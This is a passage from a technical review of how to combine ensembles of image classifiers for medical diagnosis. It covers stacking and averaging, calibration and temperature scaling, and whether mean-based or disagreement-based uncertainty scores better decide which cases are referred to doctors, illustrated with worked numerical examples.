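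Researchers use "stacking" for both of the last two types. Tan and colleagues call their method a stacking ensemble, but they describe no second-level model. They combined ResNet-34 and VGG16 networks trained on different subsets of images, at different resolutions and for different lengths of time. In the terms used here, this is a mixed averaged ensemble. *An Analysis on Ensemble Learning optimized Medical Image Classification* (Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer, 2022) uses the word for any method that combines different network designs, from a plain average to a support vector machine. A report that "stacking" improved a classifier may therefore contain no evidence about learned combination.

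### Two models that both give 0.8

A small example shows what a learned combination can do that an average cannot. In a set of 2,000 images, half show disease. Each of two models gives a disease probability of 0.8 to 800 diseased and 200 healthy images, and 0.2 to the rest. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because disease is present in 800 of the 1,000 images scored 0.8 and 200 of the 1,000 scored 0.2.

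Suppose first that the models' evidence is independent given the class, meaning that among diseased images, and separately among healthy ones, one model's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Both models then give 0.8 to 640 diseased images and 40 healthy ones, so the true frequency of disease in this group is 640/680, which is 16/17 or about 0.94. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. With equal class priors, a calibrated probability of 0.8 means that the evidence favours disease by 4 to 1, and two independent pieces of evidence this strong favour it by 16 to 1. The average of the two probabilities is still 0.8.

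Now suppose that the second model is a copy of the first. Its answer adds nothing, and 0.8 is correct.

When two members both give an image a disease probability of 0.8, their outputs don't show whether the members are independent or copies of each other, so no fixed rule for combining them can be right in both cases. A logistic second-level model can tell the cases apart because it is trained on many images. A probability of 0.8 has a logit of 1.39. If the members are independent, the log-odds of disease are 2.77 when both give 0.8 and 0 when one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the fitted weights are 1 and 1. If they are copies, the fit can determine only the sum of the weights, which is 1, and a mild penalty on large weights splits it into 0.5 and 0.5. Real members fall in between. If the second member copied the first on a random half of the images and were independent on the other half,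 85.7% of the images where both give 0.8 would show disease, and the weights would be about 0.65 each.

The constant $w_0$ corrects for unequal class priors. If only 10% of images show disease, a calibrated 0.8 is much stronger evidence than it would be with equal priors, favouring disease by 36 to 1. Two independent members at 0.8 then imply a probability of 0.993. Each logit already includes the low prior, so adding the logits counts it twice, and the second-level model learns $w_0 = 2.2$ to cancel the extra count.

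The independent case with equal priors also separates calibration from error detection. The average gives 0.8 or 0.2 to the 1,360 images on which the models agree and 0.5 to the 640 on which they don't:

| Independent members | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of two | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.80 |
| Logistic second-level model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

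Averaging the models worsened calibration but made errors much easier to find, because the 640 images at 0.5 contain 320 of the 400 errors. Learning the weights restored calibration but did not change the order of the images, so it found no more errors.

### Why averaging calibrated models leads to underconfidence

Two groups of researchers showed that the underconfidence in this example is general. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a score they call the deviation from calibration. For a two-class model with probability $p$ and true label $y$ (1 or 0), it is

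$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error that the model's own probabilities imply. A calibrated model has a score of 0, and an underconfident one has a negative score because it does better than its probabilities suggest. For a plain average of $M$ members, Rahaman and Thiery derive

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{DC}(p_m)-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_m-p_n)^2\bigr]$$

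The last term is zero only if all members give identical answers. Averaging calibrated members that differ at all therefore gives a negative score, and the score is lower the more they differ. In the example above, the models differ by 0.6 on 32% of the images, so the score of the average is −0.058. Averaging helps if the members are overconfident, because their scores are positive and the subtraction moves the score of the average toward 0.

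Wu and Gales (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* by comparing confidence with accuracy. The ensemble's confidence in its label can never exceed the members' average confidence in their own labels, since each member already picks the class it rates highest. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident. If the members and the ensemble were all perfectly calibrated, there could be no gain in accuracy, which is usually the reason for building an ensemble.

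Wu and Gales also prove that if each member's probabilities sum to the correct number of cases in every class, the averaged probabilities do too. In the example, the averaged probabilities sum to exactly 1,000 diseased images. A hospital could use them to forecast its caseload, but a doctor relying on a probability of 0.8 for one patient would be misled.

### Calibrating after combining

Rahaman and Thiery tested the prediction on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs in 100 classes. Single networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ensemble of them 78.4%. The expected calibration errors were:

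| CIFAR-100 | Single networks | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| Without temperature scaling | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Temperature scaling of each network | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| Temperature scaling of the average | – | 0.034 |

Averaging improved calibration for the overconfident networks but made it much worse for the calibrated ones. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the average on validation images. In their experiments the best temperature was always below 1, which moves probabilities away from 0.5. In the two-model example, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.8 into 16/17, so one fitted temperature can replace the second-level model when the members are equally good.

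Calibration worsened as the ensemble grew. With only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the calibration error rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen, although the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. These networks had trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and often leaves a network underconfident before any averaging. Averaging Monte Carlo dropout passes also raised the calibration error, from 0.049 to 0.091, with mixup on CIFAR-100.

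The effect was smaller on retinal photographs. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, using a total of 5,000 images for training and validation. Averaging the networks' predictions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.4%, but also raised the calibration error from 0.030 to 0.049. Temperature scaling of the average lowered the error to 0.029.

Fitting one shared temperature to all members so that their average is calibrated worked about as well. It leaves each member slightly overconfident, and averaging cancels this. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that the two approaches perform comparably but warns that any scaling before averaging can change the predicted class, whereas scaling afterwards cannot. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, scaling afterwards also leaves the referral order unchanged, as it does for a single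 network.

A single temperature cannot correct for members of very different quality. Wu and Gales combined four network designs on CIFAR-100, one of which was LeNet, a small design from the 1990s that reached only 49% accuracy even as an ensemble of ten. The other three reached 81% to 83%. With equal weights, the combination had 83.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.155. When Wu and Gales learned the weights from validation images, LeNet's weight fell to 0.01, accuracy rose only to 83.7%, and the calibration error dropped to 0.037. Leaving LeNet out and averaging the other three gave a similar calibration error of 0.033. Temperature scaling after the combination reduced the error further in all three cases, to between 0.011 and 0.020.

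### Overfitting on small medical datasets

A second-level model needs labelled images that the members have not trained on, and hospitals often have few to spare. With $M$ members and $C$ classes, a logistic model that takes every probability as input has $C(MC+1)$ weights, so the number of weights grows quickly with the number of classes.

Müller and colleagues reserved 10% of each dataset for fitting the combination, which left few images per weight. For slides of colorectal tissue, they had 500 images, while a logistic model combining nine networks across eight classes has 584 weights. For chest X-rays with three classes, they had 290 images for 84 weights, and only about 22 of those images would have shown COVID-19. They used a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting but also limits how much the model can learn from the data.

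Rahaman and Thiery saw overfitting in a related setting when they tried two richer forms of temperature scaling, one with a separate factor for each class and the other with a whole matrix of factors. On their very small validation sets, neither did better than a single temperature. Even a single temperature is unreliable when fitted on 50 validation images. For the average of the CIFAR-10 networks, scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.139 to 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across different draws of those 50 images.

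### Stacking, bagging and augmentation on four medical datasets

Müller and colleagues compared the main ways of combining predictions on colorectal tissue slides, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal photographs. They trained nine network designs, most of them standard at the time, and tried 12 rules for combining them, including learned ones. Their main measure was the F1 score, which balances the share of diseased cases caught against the share of positive calls that are correct. The median scores were:

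| Median F1 score | Colorectal tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Bagging | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Different designs combined | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Müller and colleagues summarise the last row as a gain of up to 13%. That figure is relative to the median single network, which is weaker than the one a hospital would choose, so it overstates what a hospital would gain. Compared with the best single design, the best combination gained 0.06 on skin lesions and 0.04 on retinal photographs. The two easier datasets left little room for improvement.

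On skin lesions, learned combination did not improve on the plain average, which scored 0.82. A support vector machine also scored 0.82, logistic regression 0.81, and a decision tree 0.67, below the best single network at 0.76. Wolpert expected sophisticated second-level models to clearly beat the average, but they did not here, at least when fitted on a few hundred to a few thousand images.

On the retinal photographs, the learned models were more accurate than the plain average (0.92 for logistic regression against 0.87), but their average sensitivity across the five grades was lower (0.45 against 0.53). Müller and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight they gave rare classes when training the networks. The plain average keeps that emphasis, whereas the second-level model learned from images in their natural proportions and shifted toward the common class. This shift would be expected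 to bring the probabilities closer to the true frequencies, but they did not measure calibration or error detection.

Test-time augmentation did little harm in Müller and colleagues' experiments, unlike in Medeiros's. Müller and colleagues had trained their networks on flipped and rotated images, so the 15 altered copies used at test time resembled the training images. Their images were also much larger than Medeiros's. Test-time augmentation required no further training. Bagging took 1,002 hours on top of the 213 hours for the single networks, and fitting all the rules for combining different network designs took less than six minutes.

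### Disagreement between foundation models on whole slides

Pathology software increasingly starts from foundation models, large networks that learned general features from huge collections of tissue images rather than training for a particular diagnosis. In *When Foundation Models Disagree*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the disagreement between five of these models to estimate confidence. They left the foundation models unchanged and trained a separate classifier on the features from each. Their method, CALIFUSE, combines the five classifiers by fixed rules that are more complex than a plain average, but it is not a stacked ensemble because it has no trained second-level model.

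The first rule looks at the five predicted labels. If all five agree, CALIFUSE keeps the probabilities of the most confident classifier. If only some agree, it averages the two most confident of those that voted for the leading class, and if every classifier picks a different class, it averages all of them. For a two-class slide with disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the plain average is 0.76 and CALIFUSE keeps 0.9. If the last classifier gave 0.4 instead, CALIFUSE would use 0.85. This counteracts the loss of confidence from averaging when the classifiers agree. The pooled probabilities $q$ then become a decision score, where $H$ is the entropy and $C$ the number of classes:

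$$s_{\text{dec}}=1-\frac{H(q)}{\log C}$$

Under the second rule, each classifier also gives class probabilities for separate chunks of the slide, and CALIFUSE measures how much these probabilities differ between classifiers and between chunks. The final confidence is the average of the decision score and a score for how consistent the chunks are.

Shen and colleagues tested CALIFUSE on seven tasks and compared it with a plain ensemble of the same five classifiers and with the best single classifier. They chose the best single classifier separately for each measure from the test results, which biases the comparison in its favor. AUROC here is for detecting misclassification.

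| Task (classes) | ECE, best single | ECE, plain ensemble | ECE, CALIFUSE | AUROC, plain ensemble | AUROC, CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast cancer (2) | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.537 | 0.734 |
| Papillary bladder cancer (2) | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.084 | 0.483 | 0.584 |
| Kidney cancer type (3) | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.641 | 0.851 |
| Sarcoma type (6) | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.665 |
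| Glioma type (4) | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.706 | 0.823 |
| Brain tumour, broad category (11) | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.746 | 0.882 |
| Brain tumour, exact type (30) | 0.209 | 0.190 | 0.076 | 0.587 | 0.778 |

CALIFUSE cut calibration error by roughly half or more on four tasks, but on two others it barely helped or did worse. For broad categories of brain tumour, the error fell only from 0.036 to 0.035, and for kidney cancer the plain ensemble did better, at 0.034 against 0.042. The kidney difference is smaller than the variation between test folds, and it reversed when Shen and colleagues used three or four foundation models. The plain ensemble was already well calibrated on both tasks, so there was little to gain. CALIFUSE was still much better at ranking errors on these two tasks, with scores rising from 0.64 to 0.85 and from 0.75 to 0.88.

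The plain ensemble had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) than the best single classifier on six of the seven tasks, and a lower calibration error on all seven. It was worse at ranking its errors on all seven, though by only 0.001 on gliomas.

Two things limit how much credit CALIFUSE deserves for calibration. Shen and colleagues applied no temperature scaling to either method, although their plots show that the plain ensemble was underconfident on three tasks, which a single temperature fitted after averaging is meant to correct. Fitting one might have closed much of the gap. CALIFUSE's confidence is also not a probability. With two classes, a pooled probability of 0.9 gives a decision score of only 0.53, and perfectly consistent chunks raise the final confidence to 0.77. Its match with observed accuracy is empirical and may not carry over to other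 tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest adding temperature scaling where doctors need to read the score as a probability.

The gain in ranking was measured against a weak baseline. The plain ensemble's confidence was the average of the five classifiers' own confidence scores, so a slide could score high even when confident classifiers contradicted each other. The distance between the averaged probability and the decision threshold would have been a stronger baseline, because contradictory answers pull that average toward the middle.

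## What do mean-based and variance-based scores measure?

An ensemble produces several probabilities for each image, but a referral rule needs a single score. A mean-based score depends only on the average of the members' probabilities, and a variance-based score depends on how far they spread around that average.

The choice between mean-based and variance-based scores matters because they can rank the same patients in opposite orders. Theory, simulation and measurement mostly favour the mean-based score for finding errors, although the best-known theorem supporting it proves less than it seems to.

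### Distance from the threshold and entropy of the average

Suppose $M$ members give an image the disease probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$, and the ensemble labels the image positive if $\bar p\ge t$. The threshold-distance score is

$$U_{\text{mean}}=1-|\bar p-t|$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 when the average lies exactly on the threshold. The other common mean-based score is the entropy of the average,

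$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693 when the average is 0.5.

Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* that the threshold-distance score and entropy rank images identically if the threshold is 0.5. At other thresholds, the rankings can differ. With a threshold of 0.3, an image with an average of 0.32 has a threshold-distance score of 0.98, and one with an average of 0.48 scores only 0.82. Entropy ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.63 and 0.69. This matters in medicine because the threshold is usually deliberately set to a value other than 0.5. Jin and colleagues, for example, set it to reach a chosen false positive rate on development images.

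If doctors review only the negatives, the threshold-distance score ranks images by their average probability of disease, because every negative lies below the threshold. Reviewing the most uncertain tenth of the negatives then means reviewing the tenth with the highest average probability, which amounts to adding a second, lower threshold. Entropy ranks the negatives in the same order if the threshold is 0.5 or less. With a threshold of 0.7, entropy would send an image with an average probability of 0.50 to the doctor before one at 0.68.

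### Variance and Jensen-Shannon disagreement

The usual variance-based score is the sample variance, the square of the standard deviation used for dropout passes:

$$U_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Tan and colleagues print this formula without the square, and Jin and colleagues repeat the mistake. Without the square, the score would be zero for every image, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Their proofs use the correct variance.

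Jensen-Shannon disagreement measures the spread with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It averages the divergence of each member from the ensemble's average:

$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[p_m\log\frac{p_m}{\bar p}+(1-p_m)\log\frac{1-p_m}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

Tan and colleagues' printed version of this score also has an error, since it leaves out the term for the healthy class.

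Many researchers call the same quantity mutual information. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) explains that, with equal weights, the disagreement equals the mutual information between the prediction and the identity of the member. If a member is chosen at random and a label is drawn from its probabilities, the mutual information is how much, on average, learning which member was chosen would reduce uncertainty about the label. If all members give the same probability, learning this doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the score is zero.

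A cruder measure is the share of member pairs that predict different labels. It misses differences in probability that do not cross the classification threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, members that predict 0.05 and 0.45 count as agreeing.

### Two patients in opposite order

Suppose an ensemble of five members classifies two patients using a threshold of 0.5. For patient A, all five members give a disease probability of 0.45. For patient B, four members give 0.05 and one gives 0.95.

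| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Threshold-distance score | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.688 | 0.539 |
| Sample variance | 0 | 0.162 |
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | 0 | 0.341 |

The ensemble labels both patients negative. A doctor with time to review only one would choose patient A using either mean-based score, but patient B using either variance-based score.

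If the average is calibrated, patient A has a 45% chance of disease and patient B has a 23% chance, so patient A should come first. Patient B might still deserve priority because the average may be wrong. For example, the member that gives 0.95 may be the only one that recognises a rare lesion, with the other members pulling the average down. The average doesn't show this disagreement, since it would also be 0.23 if every member gave 0.23.

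Tan and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide disagreement in this way. They object to variance-based scores because these can miss uncertainty that the members share. If every member gives 0.5, the variance is zero, even though the ensemble can do no better than guess.

### Entropy already contains the disagreement

A short calculation connects the scores. Expanding the logarithms in the formula for $D$ gives the negative entropy of each member plus terms in $\log\bar p$ and $\log(1-\bar p)$. Because the members' probabilities average to $\bar p$, these last terms add up to the entropy of the average, so

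$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D$$

The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus their disagreement. For patient A, this is 0.688 + 0. For patient B, it is 0.199 + 0.341, so disagreement makes up 63% of the total. Referring images by disagreement alone ignores the uncertainty in each member's own prediction, which is all of the uncertainty for patient A.

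The variance belongs to a similar identity:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that both identities follow one pattern. It starts from a loss function, a rule for penalising predictions. The total uncertainty is the loss to expect from predicting with the average, if each member is equally likely to be right. One part of this loss would remain even if one knew which member was right, and the rest is due to not knowing. Logarithmic loss leads to entropy and mutual information, the Brier score leads to variance, and a loss of 1 for each wrong label leads to a third split:

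| Loss behind the split | Patient A: total = within members + disagreement | Patient B: total = within members + disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.688 = 0.688 + 0 | 0.539 = 0.199 + 0.341 |
| Brier (halved for two classes) | 0.248 = 0.248 + 0 | 0.177 = 0.048 + 0.130 |
| Wrong label | 0.45 = 0.45 + 0 | 0.23 = 0.05 + 0.18 |

The numbers for patient B do not always add up exactly because they are rounded. The Brier row has a variance of 0.130 instead of 0.162 because it divides by five, the number of members, instead of four. With two classes, all three totals rise as the average approaches 0.5, so they rank images identically.

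Sample variance and mutual information both measure disagreement between ensemble members, but they can rank images differently. If two members give one image probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11, and another 0.40 and 0.55, the sample variance is larger for the second image (0.011 against 0.005), but the mutual information is larger for the first (0.026 against 0.011). This happens because mutual information is more sensitive to a given difference in probability when the average is close to 0 or 1.

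Researchers often interpret the uncertainty within ensemble members as data uncertainty and the disagreement between members as model uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) examines whether entropy and mutual information are suitable measures of the two, which is disputed. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism with measures that use the variance for each class.

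### Why referral needs the total

Suppose a photograph of an eye is so blurred that no classifier could tell whether the eye is diseased, and half of the eyes in such photographs are. Well-trained ensemble members would all give a disease probability of 0.5. They would agree completely, but the predicted label would be wrong half the time.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put this argument in general form. The classifier's expected loss on an image, its risk, is the sum of the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, $A^*$, and the excess over it, which they call regret, $E^*$. Mutual information and variance estimate regret under different loss functions. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for a system that must limit both its risk and its regret has the form

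$$(1-\lambda)A^*(x)+\lambda E^*(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1$$

If the only aim is to minimize errors among the accepted images, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and both parts count equally, so the score ranks images by total risk. Regret alone, with $\lambda=1$, is the best score only when the aim is to reduce avoidable errors and unavoidable ones are acceptable. A clinic that wants a doctor to catch missed diseases has no reason to accept either kind of error.

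The theorem concerns the true risk and the true regret, which a hospital cannot observe. It does not guarantee that a particular ensemble's entropy is the best score computable from its members. For example, if all the members are overconfident, their entropy understates the risk.

Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 ways to estimate uncertainty on images that several people had labelled, using the spread of the human labels as a stand-in for the truth. On most of the datasets, ranking images by true risk or by true regret gave much the same order. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 everyday photographs, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. A perfect measure of regret would therefore find errors almost as well as a perfect measure of risk.

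Separate estimates of the two parts might have been most useful on the two datasets where the two quantities clearly differed. Even there, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimal trade-offs than its best single estimate. Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images, which favoured the combinations.

The best score also depends on the task, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025). They recommend total uncertainty for referral, computed with the task's loss. Mutual information did best in their experiments at detecting images unlike the training data.

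### Three scores on the same thyroid scans

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, compared the scores on a real medical task. They trained five networks of one design to classify lumps in the thyroid gland as benign or malignant and calibrated each network separately on 200 images. The 5,000 ultrasound images served in turn as test images, 1,000 at a time. All three scores ranked the same set of predictions, with an average accuracy of 88.8%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the results. Lower is better for the AURC and the AUGRC:

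| Score | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC for misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 0.0304 | about 0.76 |
| Sample variance | 0.0362 | 0.0262 | about 0.80 |
| Highest probability in the average | 0.0310 | 0.0230 | about 0.83 |

The AUROC values come from Traub and colleagues' formula, which converts AUGRC to AUROC when the accuracy is known. On every test fold, the mean-based score was best and mutual information was worst.

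The relation between logits and probabilities suggests why variance did better than mutual information. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, show that if the members' logits differ only slightly, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, then

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\sigma_a^2$$

By the same reasoning, the variance of the probabilities is about $[\bar p(1-\bar p)]^2\sigma_a^2$. The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 and 0.09 at an average of 0.9. The same scatter in the logits therefore gives 2.8 times as much mutual information near the threshold as at 0.9, but 7.7 times as much variance. Variance thus gives more weight than mutual information to images near the threshold, which the mean-based score also flags as likely errors. Sadib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

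The choice of score made less difference in a complete triage rule. Sadib and colleagues' rule sent an image to a radiologist if its uncertainty was high or its probability of cancer was intermediate, and otherwise suggested a biopsy or no biopsy. With mutual information, the rule suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of the malignant images, against 0.22% with variance and 0.14% with the mean-based score. The confidence intervals for these rates overlap. Radiologists would have reviewed between 30% and 32% of all images with each score. The check for intermediate probabilities probably narrowed the gap, because it is a mean-based test and was part of all three versions. Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as their main score because they set out to study disagreement, although they acknowledge that it ranked errors worst.

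Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared several measures of disagreement on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch medical centres. They used six kinds of model, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and averaged accuracy over all levels of referral. The average was 0.960 for mutual information and 0.963 for both variance and a score that sums the members' distances from their median. On slides from centres with other scanners, the figures were 0.964, 0.967 and 0.968 respectively.

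Wang and colleagues attribute the small differences to accuracy that was already high before any referral, which left little room for improvement. They did not include a mean-based score, so their results apply only to the choice among measures of disagreement.

### A theorem in favour of the mean

Tan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to prefer the mean-based score, and they also found it modestly better on retinal photographs. They treat the members' probabilities for image $i$ as independent draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. A larger $\alpha_i$ stands for more severe disease. They also assume that $\alpha_i+\beta_i$ equals the same constant $k$ for every image. The mean and variance of the members' probabilities are then

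$$\mu_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{k},\qquad v_i=\frac{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}{k+1}$$

Take two images with means of at most 0.5, where image $j$ shows more severe disease than image $i$. A good score should rank $j$ as more uncertain, since it is more likely to be a missed disease. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the expected scores of $j$ and $i$. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its average, gives

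$$P\bigl(U(x_i)\ge U(x_j)\bigr)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,U(x_i)+\mathrm{Var}\,U(x_j)}{\Delta^2}$$

For the mean-based score, $\Delta$ is $\mu_j-\mu_i$. For the variance, $\Delta$ is always smaller, at $(\mu_j-\mu_i)(1-\mu_i-\mu_j)/(k+1)$. By the theorem, the chance of a wrong order is at most of order $1/(n\Delta^2)$ for both scores, where $n$ is the number of members. Tan and colleagues conclude that the mean-based score is probably more robust.

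Which of the two values of $\Delta$ is larger depends on the units. If $k$ is 4 and the means are 0.1 and 0.3, $\Delta$ is 0.2 for the mean and 0.024 for the variance. If the members' outputs are in percentages instead, these values become 20 and 240, so the variance has the larger difference. The change of units doesn't affect how either score ranks the images. The order $1/(n\Delta^2)$ omits the variances in the numerator of Chebyshev's inequality, which also depend on the units.

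A smaller upper limit on the chance of an error also doesn't prove that the chance itself is smaller.

Fixing $\alpha+\beta$ makes the variance a function of the mean, so the variance cannot contain any information that the mean lacks. Tan and colleagues note that both scores give the same ranking with an infinitely large ensemble. With a finite ensemble, the variance gives the same information with more noise. The assumption excludes the case where a variance-based score could help, in which two images have the same mean but different amounts of disagreement. For example, patient A's variance of zero would need an infinitely large $\alpha+\beta$, while patient B's variance would need a value of about 0.09.

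Jin and colleagues restate the theorem with the same proof. They checked the beta assumption by plotting the members' probabilities for selected images and drawing a fitted beta curve over each histogram. A good fit for each image would support the shape of the distribution, but would not show that $\alpha+\beta$ is the same for all images.

### Signal and noise

A fairer comparison divides the difference between the expected scores by its noise:

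$$R=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,U(x_i)+\mathrm{Var}\,U(x_j)}}$$

Changing the units multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so $R$ stays the same. The larger $R$ is, the less often random variation between ensembles reverses the order of the two images.

Suppose $\alpha+\beta=4$, the two images have means of 0.1 and 0.3, and the ensemble has ten members. The averages differ by 0.2 in expectation, and the noise in that difference is 0.077, a ratio of about 2.6. The sample variances differ by 0.024 in expectation, and the noise, which depends on the fourth moments of the beta distributions, is 0.023, a ratio of about 1.0. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the mean-based score would put the two images in the wrong order in about 0.5% of ensembles, and the variance would do so in about 15%. Chebyshev's inequality gives much looser upper limits of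 15% and 95%.

The mean's advantage over the variance grows as predictions approach the threshold. For means of 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.1 for the average and 0.2 for the variance. The beta variance follows $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is nearly flat around 0.5, so it hardly differs between two images with means near 0.5. For a clinic reviewing uncertain negatives with a threshold near 0.5, these are the images whose order matters most.

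Tan and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in these two cases, though their published argument does not establish it. The calculation still assumes that $\alpha+\beta$ is constant and that the members err independently. Testing whether disagreement can add information beyond the mean requires a model in which members disagree more on some images than on others with the same mean.

### When disagreement adds information

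Bernardino and Aparicio study such a model. Their motivation is the checking of suspected deepfake videos, where reviewers can open only a small share of the clips, but the mathematics does not depend on the kind of image. Each case has a true label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and belongs to an ordinary or a shifted regime. The shifted regime stands for unfamiliar material on which the members scatter more. Member $m$ outputs the logit

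$$a_m=y\gamma+u+\varepsilon_m$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the true signal, and $u$ is ambiguity in the case itself, which has variance $s^2$ and shifts every member's logit equally. Each member also has its own noise $\varepsilon_m$, with variance $\tau_0^2$ in the ordinary regime and $\tau_1^2$ in the shifted one. All the noise is normally distributed.

Averaging $M$ members reduces their own noise but leaves the shared ambiguity untouched. In regime $z$ (0 for ordinary and 1 for shifted), the average logit therefore has the variance

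$$v_z=s^2+\frac{\tau_z^2}{M}$$

If the ensemble takes its label from the sign of the average logit, and $r$ is the distance of that average from zero, the probability that the label is wrong is

$$q_z(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\gamma r/v_z}}$$

When the average logit is the same distance from zero, a label is less reliable in the shifted regime because the average is noisier. The regime cannot be observed, but a large spread among the logits, measured by their sample variance, makes the shifted regime more likely. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that if $\tau_1>\tau_0$, the probability of an error rises with the spread at any fixed $r>0$. Two images with the same average logit can then belong at different places in the queue, and a score that uses both the average and the spread performs better than the average alone. If the members scatter equally in both regimes, the spread adds nothing and the entropy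 of the average logit's probability gives the best possible ranking.

How much the spread can add depends on the size of the ensemble. For every $r$,

$$q_1(r)-q_0(r)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\cdot 0.23\cdot\frac{\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2}{s^2}$$

Knowing the spread cannot change the estimated probability of an error by more than this, so the limit on how much the spread can help shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. The two regimes become easier to tell apart as $M$ grows, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions of the spread grows in proportion to $M-1$. It is 24.5 times as large with 50 members as with 3.

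This example shows the effect and how loose the limit is for small ensembles. Let $\gamma=1$, $s=0.5$, $\tau_0=0.3$ and $\tau_1=1.8$, and take a case whose average logit is 0.5 from zero.

| Members | Chance of error, ordinary regime | Chance of error, shifted regime | Difference | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.966 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.290 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.058 |

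With three members, knowing the regime changes the chance of an error more than tenfold. With 50 members, averaging removes most of the extra noise in the shifted regime, and the remaining errors come mostly from the shared ambiguity, which causes no disagreement among the members.

### Simulations with 3 to 50 members

Bernardino and Aparicio then simulated ensembles from the mathematical model, with no trained detector or real images, to see how many errors each score would find. They used eight ensemble sizes from 3 to 50 and five ratios of $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ from 1 to 6, with 40% of cases in the shifted regime. Each of the 40 settings had 200 simulated studies of 15,090 cases. Within a study, all scores ranked the same cases with the same labels, and reviewers read the top 10%. The ensembles had error rates of 2.3% to 9.7%.

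Disagreement alone captured fewer errors than the entropy of the average in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The gap was smallest, at 13 points, with 3 members and the highest ratio, where disagreement should in theory be most useful. With 50 members at the same ratio, the gap was 57 points.

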